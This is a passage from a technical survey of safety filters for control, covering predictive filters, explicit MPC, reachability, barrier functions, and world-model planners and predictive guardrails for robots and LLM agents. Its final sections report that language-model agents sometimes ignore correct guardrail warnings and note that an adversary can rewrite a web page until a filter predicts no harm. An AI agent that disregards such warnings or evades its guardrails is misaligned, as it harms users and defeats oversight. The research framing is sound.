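Stopping the solver early also saves time, but it is safe only if the solver has an eligible plan at every moment. When the only hard limits are on the actions, the solver can ensure this by clipping each action to its range. *Relaxed barrier function based model predictive control with hard input constraints* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung, 2026) moves the limits on the state and the terminal set into the cost function, so that only the action limits remain hard and the controller has a solution from every state. For the car, however,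 any plan that never brakes harder than 5 m/s² would then be eligible. Hitting the obstacle would only add a penalty, and the controller might choose such a plan because it is faster. If the obstacle has to remain a hard limit, the controller still needs a stored plan to fall back on.

### Solving only when necessary

A safety filter changes nothing while the policy's actions are safe, so it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. An *event-triggered* filter first runs a quick test on the policy's proposed action and calls the solver only if the test fails. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) applies this to a small neural network that controls the liquid levels in two connected tanks. The network broke the level limits several times on its own but never with the filter, which called the solver only when a level came close to a limit.

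The filter ran 66.0% faster than Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter with a predictive control barrier function, which also broke a limit under the same disturbance. Part of the time saving is unrelated to event triggering, because the older filter solves two optimisation problems at each step and the new one solves at most one.

In a second test, the network had to heat a building with as little energy as possible while a disturbance constantly cooled it. Energy use is lowest at the edge of the comfort range, so the solver ran at every step and event triggering saved no computation. In the example of the car whose policy always proposes top speed, the solver would never run on an empty road but would run at every step during the last four seconds before the obstacle. Event triggering therefore lowers the average computing load but not the peak, so the computer must still be fast enough to run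 the solver at every step.

A policy that stays away from the limits triggers the solver less often. In a third test, the system had to stay inside a moving tube. It needed the solver frequently when it had no control of its own, but only in the first few steps when a network trained to follow the centre of the tube controlled it. It needed the solver in those steps because it had started near the edge.

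A stronger disturbance in the tank test forced the filter to use a shorter horizon and keep the levels closer to its terminal set, because the margins for disturbances grow along the horizon. *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics* (2024) uses an event-triggered filter for robots and builds the safe set from the data used to train the policy. At each step, the filter draws a flat boundary through the nearest data points. This boundary is quick to check, but it can admit states outside the set where the set's real edge curves inwards.

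A controller can also use event triggering to decide when to act next. In *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2021), the controller calculates how long its current action will remain safe and waits that long before acting again. On a simulated vehicle, it solved about half as many quadratic programs as a controller with a fixed period, and it stayed safe where the fixed-period controller did not. The total saving in computation is probably less than half, because each event also requires another quadratic program and four linear programs to calculate the waiting time.

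A safety filter takes time to compute a new action, so *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting the solver early enough for the old action to remain safe until the new one takes effect. The method keeps two running totals, modelled on the way a neuron charges and fires. One tracks how fast the safety margin is shrinking, and the other tracks how far the current action has drifted from the desired one. The solver starts when either total reaches its threshold. The proof covers linear systems. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the method stayed safe with fewer solver calls than a fixed-period filter with an added margin for delay.

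### Larger and smaller computers

Parallel hardware, such as the graphics processor Fang and Chou used for a four-legged robot, does not change the planning problem, so a designer can use it without weakening the guarantee. But the machine then depends on that hardware, its power supply and any connection to it.

Controllers that sample plans can draw more samples with more processors. If one plan in 10,000 is safe, 1,000 random samples have a 9.5% chance of including a safe one. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 samples and to 99.3% with 50,000.

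Microcontrollers have too little memory and speed for a general solver. TinyMPC, an open-source solver for such chips, uses the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM). Each round has three steps:

1. Find the best plan while ignoring the limits.
2. Clip the plan to the limits.
3. Adjust the cost so that the two versions move closer together.

With a linear model, the first step follows a formula, and the designer can calculate the matrices that take the most computation in advance. The chip then only has to multiply and add, which is enough to control a palm-sized drone. But the stored matrices are valid for only one linear model. If the solver stops early, the two versions of the plan still differ. One matches the simulator but may break a limit, and the other stays within the limits but may be physically impossible.

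*Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) uses a related solver to combine learning with MPC. A neural network sets the parameters of the planning problem for each state, and MPC then calculates the action. This calculation still includes the limits, so the network cannot simply bypass them. During training, the method adds random noise to the action to encourage exploration. The noisy action may break limits that the plan met, so training on a real machine would need a further safeguard.

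### Storing every answer in a table

*Explicit MPC* solves the planning problem for all states in advance. For a linear simulator with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the solution divides the permitted states into regions with flat sides. Within each region, the best action is a linear function of the state:

$$u_0 = F_r x + G_r \quad \text{if } x \text{ lies in region } r$$

The controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply this formula.

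Consider a cart on a rail that should move to a mark. Its state is its position $x$ relative to the mark, and its action $u$ moves it by at most 1 m per step, so the next position is $x+u$. With a one-step horizon, the controller minimises

$$(x+u)^2+u^2.$$

The minimum is at $u=-x/2$. When the cart is more than 2 m from the mark, this move would exceed the one-metre limit, so the cart moves one metre instead. The table therefore has three regions. In the middle region the cart moves halfway to the mark, and in the region on each side it moves at its limit.

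With a two-step horizon and the same cost for each step, the table for positive $x$ is:

| Position | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.67 m | $-0.6x$ | $-0.2x$ |
| 1.67 to 3 m | $-1$ | $-(x-1)/2$ |
| Above 3 m | $-1$ | $-1$ |

The negative side mirrors this one, which makes five regions in total. Each further step adds two more, so a ten-step horizon has 21.

Machines with more state variables need far more regions. Each planned action can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. With $m$ actions and $N$ steps, there are up to $3^{Nm}$ combinations, each of which may need its own region. One action and ten steps give 59,049 combinations, and the cart uses only 21 of them. Two actions over the same ten steps give about 3.5 billion. Limits on the state add combinations, and more of the possible combinations actually occur when there are more state variables.

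Grieder and colleagues counted the regions for randomly generated linear systems with two actions. In one set of tests, a standard method needed an average of 218 regions for two state variables and 897 for three. Systems with four could easily need more than 10,000, and the calculations then had so many numerical problems that they tested no systems with more than three. Constructing and checking a controller took less than a minute for fewer than 100 regions and up to several hours for more than 1,000. A modern computer would be faster, but the number of regions would be the same.

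Explicit MPC gives exactly the same action as solving the problem online, so it loses no safety. It can also make safety easier to prove. Grieder and colleagues start with a one-step horizon and remove every state from which the controller would later have no plan that satisfies the constraints. If the remaining states don't form the maximal safe set, they lengthen the horizon and repeat. They also check that the controller brings the system to rest. Compared with the standard method, this shortened the horizon by an average of 72% and removed 69% of the regions, while the objective the controller minimizes rose by only 0.06%. For small linear systems, the designer can therefore determine exactly how long the horizon needs to be.

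*Predictive Safety Filter Using System Level Synthesis* applies the same idea to safety filters, proposing an explicit predictive filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances.

### Training a network to imitate MPC

A neural network can replace the table. The designer solves the planning problem for many states and trains the network to reproduce the first action of each solution. Evaluating the network takes a fixed, short time, however long the planning horizon was.

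He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, write that such networks can achieve satisfactory safety and speed, but depend on expert data and adapt poorly to new situations. Small errors matter most at the edge of the safe set, where braking even 2% too gently leads to a collision. The network also has no examples from irrecoverable states, because MPC finds no plan there.

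Model predictive shielding can restore the safety guarantee by checking the network's output with a single rollout, whereas a sampling planner might need a thousand. The guarantee then depends on the simulator and the backup policy, and the network affects only how well the car drives.

The check can be a learned function. The filter in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* took 0.14 seconds on average and at most 0.26 seconds. On average, it was about 36 times faster than the robust MPC controller, although the paper's text says 40 to 50 times. The slower controller is less conservative because it adjusts both its plan and its corrections to the current state. For systems that follow different linear equations in different regions, *Efficient and safe learning-based control of piecewise affine systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes filters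 that need no optimisation while the machine is running.

### Storing the safe actions

Another option is to store only which actions are safe and let reinforcement learning choose among them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use MPC offline to compute a *feasible state-action space*, the set of all state-action pairs from which the system can keep satisfying its constraints. During and after training, a filter replaces any action outside this set with a nearby one inside it.

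For the car, the table has to store only one number for each state, the gentlest safe braking, because any harder braking is also safe. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, that number is 2.4 m/s², the same value the predictive filter found by optimisation, but the table gives it in one lookup without any simulation.

A table covering distances up to 100 m in half-metre steps and speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of 0.25 m/s has 201 × 81 = 16,281 entries. When the car's distance or speed falls between entries, the filter should round distance down and speed up, so that rounding makes the car brake more.

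Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a real laboratory machine with a single degree of freedom, where the policy explored safely and learned a stable behaviour. This is useful evidence that the filter works on hardware, but the main difficulty is scaling to machines with more joints. Each added joint brings at least two more state variables and one more action variable, and a full table grows exponentially with the number of variables. Every error in the simulator also carries over into the stored set it produces.

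### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the maximal safe set itself. Let $g(x)$ be the distance to the failure set, which is negative inside it. For the car, $g$ is simply the distance $d$ to the obstacle. A discrete version of the calculation starts with $V_0 = g$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u\in U}V_k\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V_k(x)$ is the smallest distance from failure over the next $k$ steps when the controller keeps that smallest distance as large as possible. The states with $V_k(x)\ge 0$ are those from which the system can avoid failure for $k$ steps. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues call this set a *viability kernel* in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. With an infinite horizon, it is the maximal safe set.

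After enough rounds to cover one second, the car's kernel contains the same states in which a controller with a one-second horizon finds a plan. It still includes the state at 17.5 m and 20 m/s, from which a collision is unavoidable. The kernel shrinks with each further round until the rounds cover 4 seconds, after which it stays the same and $V(x)=d-v^2/10$. A filter can then test an action by simulating one step and looking up $V$ for the resulting state.

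The computer usually has to store $V$ on a grid. With 100 points for each state variable and 4 bytes per value, the grid grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
| 13, as in the simplified quadruped | $10^{26}$ | Impossible |

Each round of the calculation also has to cover every grid point, so the method suits machines with few state variables. Even for these machines, the designer needs a margin for errors between the grid points.

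A filter that uses the maximal safe set can leave the policy as much freedom as possible. Wabersich and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. They first derived a safe set from a standard linear controller. By their figures, this set covers only about 17% of the permitted states, while the maximal safe set covers about half, according to a linearised calculation. A simple filter that switched to the safe controller at the edge of the smaller set kept the pendulum within its limits but made the motor torque jump rapidly back and forth. They then calculated the maximal set on a grid of 101 × 201 points, which is small enough for an ordinary computer.

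### Writing down a barrier function

An ordinary control barrier function imposes the same condition as the Backup CBF, $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, but takes the safety margin $h$ from a formula instead of simulating a backup manoeuvre. For the car, with $h=d-v^2/10$ and an acceleration $a$ that is negative when braking, the condition becomes

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 50 m and 20 m/s, $h$ is 10 m. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the acceleration must be at most −2.5 m/s², so the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the policy proposes anything gentler. This takes a few arithmetic operations and no rollout.

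The difficulty is finding a formula for which some permitted action always satisfies the condition. Suppose a designer chooses $h=d-v$ to keep the car at least one second away from the obstacle. When the gap is exactly one second, the condition requires braking at $v$ m/s², or 20 m/s² at top speed, which is more than the brakes can deliver. A four-second gap, $h=d-4v$, works because it never requires braking at more than 5 m/s², but at top speed the car must stay 80 m away, twice its braking distance. He et al. (2026) also report that barrier functions written by hand can be unsafe or far too cautious.

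A known barrier function may also be hard to use. In continuous time, the condition is linear in the action for many machines, so the filter solves a small quadratic program. In discrete time, the filter must evaluate $h$ at the next simulated state. If the simulator is nonlinear or $h$ is a neural network, this usually makes the problem nonconvex, and the solver may miss the best action.

He and colleagues avoid this by learning a function $Q(x,u)$ of the state and action together, with $Q\le0$ for safe actions. $Q$ can depend on the state in a complicated way, but they make it convex and quadratic in the action so that the filter's problem is easy to solve. To produce the training data, they start with a small safe set and predict up to $k$ steps ahead to find the states from which the system can safely reach it. Increasing $k$ never shrinks the set of states they find. They do this prediction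 during training instead of while the filter runs. Their guarantee requires the learning error to be smaller than the margin they build into the constraints. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls.

In *Safety, Stability and Performance in Learning-Based Control Using Predictive Control Methods*, Didier (2025) similarly replaces the exact predictive control barrier function, which normally requires an extra optimisation at every step, with an approximation that is faster to use.

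### Stored functions compared with online prediction

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive filters as shifting the effort from computing a safe set in advance to optimising online. The three methods compare as follows:

| | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Ordinary control barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before use | Calculate a value at every grid point | Find a valid formula or train one | Find a terminal set, which may be small |
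| Work per action | Look up a stored value | Solve a problem with one constraint, one step ahead | Solve a problem over the whole horizon |
| Caution | Least, apart from grid errors | Depends on the formula | Falls as the horizon grows |
| New limits | Repeat the calculation | Find a new formula | Change the constraint and check the terminal set |

How well a stored function handles change depends on what its state includes. If a crate lands on the road closer than the old obstacle, the car's formula still works because distance is an input. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the formula has to change from $d-v^2/10$ to $d-v^2/5$. A pedestrian crossing the road adds two positions and two speeds to the state, which increases the grid from 10,000 points to a trillion. A predictive filter only has to simulate the pedestrian's likely path, but it must do this before every action. Its terminal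 set must also account for where the pedestrian may go next.

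## Does the method work when the simulator is itself a learned AI model?

Planning with a learned AI model works well enough for a robot arm to pick up objects in an unfamiliar room and for software agents to complete more tasks on the web. But the safety guarantees do not carry over, because they require a bound on the simulator's error and a safe terminal set, and nobody has established either for such models.

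The learned simulators described so far mostly predict a few measured quantities, such as joint angles and speeds. A *world model* can instead start from raw observations, such as camera images. It may predict the next image, a description of the next web page, or a *latent state*, which is a long list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from an image.

With a latent state, the designer can't write down the failure set directly. The car's controller checks its constraint by reading one predicted number, the distance to the obstacle. No single number in a latent state has such a meaning, so the designer has to either train a second model to recognise failure or leave the constraint out.

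### Planning towards a picture

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a world model in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict the latent representation of hidden parts of each clip. Then they froze this network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The second network, V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned"), predicts the latent state a quarter of a second ahead. Its inputs are the current latent state, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the opening of the gripper, and the commanded changes to the hand and gripper. The latent state of one image contains about 360,000 numbers.

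The user specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result. The planner then minimises

$$\|P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1,$$

where $z_k$ is the latent state of the current image, $s_k$ the state of the hand, $a_{1:T}$ the planned actions, $P$ the predicted latent state after them, and $z_g$ the latent state of the photograph. It searches with the cross-entropy method, executes the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) accordingly describes the method as a form of MPC.

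Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, and Cosmos, a video-generating model, after fine-tuning both on the same collection of robot recordings. They ran the Cosmos comparison in only one laboratory, and each success rate per laboratory comes from ten trials.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
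|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |
| Planning time per action | – | – | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

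Both planners in the timed comparison used one RTX 4090 graphics card, a horizon of one step and ten rounds of sampling. V-JEPA 2-AC drew 800 samples per round and Cosmos drew 80, so each simulated action took about 2 ms with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 ms with Cosmos, a factor of 150. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites the 15-fold difference in planning time as a comparison under similar conditions, but that figure understates the advantage of predicting latent states. Cosmos might have succeeded more often with 800 samples per round, but planning each action would then have taken about 40 minutes.

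Planning each action for 16 seconds is tolerable here because the arm and the objects stand still in the meantime. Picking up and placing an object takes 18 steps, or almost five minutes of planning. A car at 20 m/s would travel 320 m while its computer planned one action.

The one-step horizon is enough for picking and placing only because a person supplies two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner works toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final photograph for 4. Like a feasibility governor, the intermediate photographs keep the target within reach of a short horizon. Without them, the planner would need a longer horizon, which would mean larger errors and a longer search.

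Even one-step predictions can be wrong. In one test the model rated a movement of about 5 cm as best, when the correct one was 10 cm. Replanning made up for such errors, and the hand ended within 4 cm of its goal in all three reaching tasks. The model also has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, and this inference depends on the camera's position. Assran and colleagues manually tried several positions before they found one that worked throughout.

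None of this makes the arm safe. The planner limits each movement to about 13 cm only because larger ones were rare in training. It has no failure set, so it counts a knocked-over glass only as a difference from the photograph, to be weighed against every other difference.

### Faster planning in latent space

Most of the 16 seconds goes into searching. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) identifies this repeated optimisation as the drawback of planning with V-JEPA 2, and some newer systems reduce it. *WA-JEPA* (2026) proposes a single action sequence, predicts its result and uses the prediction to revise the proposal three times. On Push-T, a benchmark in which an agent pushes a flat object into place, it took 32 ms per decision, compared with 1,047 ms for LeWM, an earlier world model that repeatedly evaluates a whole population of sequences. Across the tests, WA-JEPA was 10.8 to 32.6 times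 faster.

At 32 ms, a robot could make about 30 decisions a second. But that figure comes from pushing a flat object, a much narrower task than running a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory, so it doesn't show that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC has become 500 times faster. A planner that revises one proposal may also miss a good plan that differs greatly from its first guess.

*LeWAM* (2026) trains one model that can either produce actions directly, like an ordinary policy, or plan by scoring sampled actions with its own predictions. A designer could use the direct mode when time is short, but those actions would go unchecked. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen, as Assran and colleagues did, but trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations instead of their 62 hours of video. Because the training data differ so much, the paper does not treat the two methods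 as directly comparable.

### Learning what counts as failure

Suppose a robot has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. An engineer cannot write down the failure set as a formula, or simulate how the bag bends and the sweets slide. People can easily recognise a spill in a picture, however. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such judgements to build a safety filter in three steps:

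1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some in which it fails.
2. Label the images that show a failure and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative for the latent states of those images and positive for the others.
3. Calculate which latent states make a later failure unavoidable.

The third step applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, using $\ell(z)$ instead of the distance to the failure set and the world model instead of a hand-written simulator. A grid over latent states would be too large to compute, so reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates the value $V(z)$ and trains a safety policy to keep $V$ as high as possible. While the robot is running, the filter checks $V$ one simulated step ahead, and the safety policy takes over unless $V$ is above a threshold.

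How far ahead $V$ accounts for failures depends on its training. Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma$ to make the learning converge, which reduces the effect of distant failures on $V$. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for every safe state and −1 for every failure. A state that leads inevitably to failure in $n$ steps then has the value $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a threshold of 0.3, the filter would accept the state if failure were at least 105 steps away, or 7 seconds at 15 steps per second.

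The first test used a simulated vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle, because this problem has an exact solution to compare against. The filter received only images and the vehicle's heading, but it wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where that was possible, compared with 246 for a policy trained in the same way on the true state.

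In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a ban on contact would have been the wrong constraint. In one recorded failure the blocks lay flat at step 28, but the filter already classified the state as unsafe at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the results were:

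| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With a risk-estimating filter, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With the same filter, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter was the best of these, but the robot still toppled a block in one run out of five.

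The experiment with sweets used 1,300 recorded attempts with a real arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up a bag of Skittles safely in 150, and spilled some in the other 150. The finished filter ran 15 times a second. When a person steered the arm and jerked the bag up by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement. A policy that had learned bad habits from demonstrations with a sealed bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

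The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. An image-based filter may therefore not detect that its predictions no longer apply.

Nakamura and colleagues do not claim formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and $V$ can all be wrong. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so somebody first has to record failures, which does little harm in experiments with sweets but would be unacceptable if pedestrians could be hit.

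### Safety filters for conversations

Many AI systems act through words or software instead of motors. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac argue that safety filters can protect the users of these systems too. They would put a person's values in the objective and treat critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, as hard constraints.

In the main example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to put the kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and put it in the microwave. Each message is harmless when the chatbot sends it, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A filter that had predicted this would have changed the first instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The chatbot can still correct itself if it is certain to get another turn before the child starts the microwave. But if the child may stop reading,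 the vague instruction has already created a state from which the chatbot cannot rule out harm.

In their proposal, the state is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation and the world. An action is a message or an operation such as an online purchase. The failure set contains the internal states that the system classifies as ones where somebody's critical need may have been violated. Because the person's next action is unknown, the system keeps a set of actions the person might plausibly take and plans for the worst one. As in model predictive shielding, a monitor predicts whether a fallback policy would still work after the proposed action, and the filter replaces the action if it would not.

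Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter keeps the system out of its failure set forever, whatever the underlying AI proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor predicts correctly, that it classifies the starting state as safe, and that the person always acts within the predicted set. The filter also protects only against failures the system can detect. If a chatbot's remark hurts a user and the chatbot does not detect it, the theorem still holds, because the conversation counts as having stayed outside the failure set.

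They propose the filter as something for researchers to develop, and their evidence that current models could supply its parts is anecdotal. They showed GPT-4 the popcorn conversation and asked whether the user might have been harmed. It identified the bowl as a possible danger, but also the lack of a steam vent and the four-minute cooking time.

### Predicting the next web page

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built one of the early agents that predict the result of a step before taking it. Their agent, WebDreamer, operates websites and follows the MPC loop:

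1. Take a screenshot of the current page.
2. Have a language model propose several actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box, and discard the irrelevant ones.
3. Have a language model describe in words how the page would change after each action.
4. Have it rate each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and average several ratings.
5. Execute the action with the highest average and start again.

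Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a *reactive* agent, which picks its next action without simulating anything, and with *tree search*, which tries actions on the site itself and goes back if they lead nowhere. They used GPT-4o as the simulator and also trained a smaller one, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer, GPT-4o | WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B | Tree search |
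|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 21.9% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | 24.0% | – |

These percentages are a poor guide to the performance of today's agents, which use much stronger models. The differences between the methods are more informative, though some are small. On Mind2Web-Live, for example, prediction helped the agent complete only five more tasks out of 104. Tree search did best on VisualWebArena, but experimenters can reset its test websites, and on real websites it is rarely possible to go back after submitting an order.

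Prediction added between 20 and 29 seconds to each action:

| VisualWebArena site | Reactive, time per action | WebDreamer, time per action | WebDreamer, time per task | Tree search, time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 20 s | 45 s | 184 s | 749 s |
| Reddit | 16 s | 45 s | 234 s | 972 s |
| Shopping | 19 s | 40 s | 179 s | 786 s |

In another test, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the language model rate the proposed actions directly. This agent did only slightly better than the reactive agent, so most of the gain seems to come from the predictions.

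WebDreamer worked best with a horizon of one step. With two or three steps, it still beat the reactive agent, but by less. To continue a rollout, the language model has to generate the next action, and it often generated one that would help with the task but wasn't available on the predicted page. The rollouts therefore all began to look promising, which made them useless for choosing between actions.

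WebDreamer rates progress on the task and has no failure set, so it is a planner and not a safety filter. A click that completes the task and also publishes the user's address could still get the highest rating.

### Predictive guardrails

A *guardrail* is a separate check on what an AI agent is about to do. Most guardrails evaluate only the proposed action, while predictive ones also evaluate its likely consequences. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. A language model predicts each action's consequences and compares them with a written safety policy. If the risk is too high, the guardrail blocks the action or has the agent revise its plan. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a similar system for phones, SeerGuard, which screens the user's instruction first and then each action.

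SafePred tests a guardrail on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, and reports that it recognised long-term risks better than guardrails without prediction. Large commercial models clearly improved safety when used as the simulator, but open models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. Fine-tuning an open model with 8 billion parameters on a commercial model's predictions removed much of this difference. The remaining failures came from faulty reasoning and gaps in the written policy.

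*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* raises a problem that ordinary MPC does not have. A language-model agent may receive a correct warning as text and proceed anyway, whereas an MPC controller cannot ignore its own predictions. The paper cites earlier findings that agents rarely use a world model when it is optional and sometimes misread its output. Even forcing them to simulate every step did not help consistently. A rule outside the agent that blocks the action, like the one Bajcsy and Fisac propose, would prevent the agent from ignoring warnings, but it would also block safe actions whenever a warning was false.

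### How far the analogy holds

The systems fill the roles of MPC very unevenly:

| Role | V-JEPA 2-AC | Latent safety filter | Human-AI safety filter (proposal) | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Latent state and hand position | Latent state | AI system's internal state | Screenshot |
| Action | Small hand movement | Robot movement | Message or online operation | Click or typed text |
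| Failure set | None | Learned from labelled images | Whatever the system judges to be harm | None |
| Horizon | One step in the timed tests | One step, then a learned value | Unlimited in theory | One step worked best |
| Backup policy | None | Learned safety policy | Fallback policy, still to be trained | None |

Some of a web agent's actions, such as sending a message or submitting an order, are irreversible, so checking them beforehand is far more useful than noticing a mistake afterwards. A web agent can also often wait longer than the car can. A web page usually stays the same during the 20 to 29 extra seconds that WebDreamer needs, while the car would travel at least 400 m in that time. The computing time that rules out slow simulators on the road is therefore a much smaller obstacle for web agents.

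The failure set is harder to transfer. GPT-4 found three possible hazards in a short conversation about popcorn. A filter that treated every possible hazard as a failure would block most cooking advice. A written policy is more precise, but it covers only what the people who wrote it thought of.

Software agents also have no proven equivalent of the parked car. Doing nothing is often a good backup policy, but an agent that stops after cancelling a customer's old insurance and before buying the new one leaves the customer uninsured. Without a safe terminal set, a one-step horizon has the same weakness as the car's one-second horizon. If an agent types a password into a fake login page, the next page may look normal, and the theft may follow weeks later.

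A designer also can't simply add a margin for prediction errors. A tube around a plan needs a maximum error, measured as a distance. For the car that might be 10 cm, but there is no obvious distance between two descriptions of a web page, and a small error in wording, such as confusing "save" with "send", can have large consequences. Distances between latent states can be measured, but there is no known bound on the prediction error. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a variant of the V-JEPA approach that estimates its own uncertainty, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

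Prediction errors are even harder to bound when other people or AI agents are involved, because they react to what the system does. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore plan against every action in a predicted set. If the set is too wide, a chatbot talking to a child can hardly say anything, and if it is too narrow, the child may do something outside it. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare disasters. These assurances are weakest against somebody who wants the safety filter to fail, because that person can adapt to its predictions. For example, a fraudster can keep rewriting a web page until the filter predicts that nothing bad will happen.
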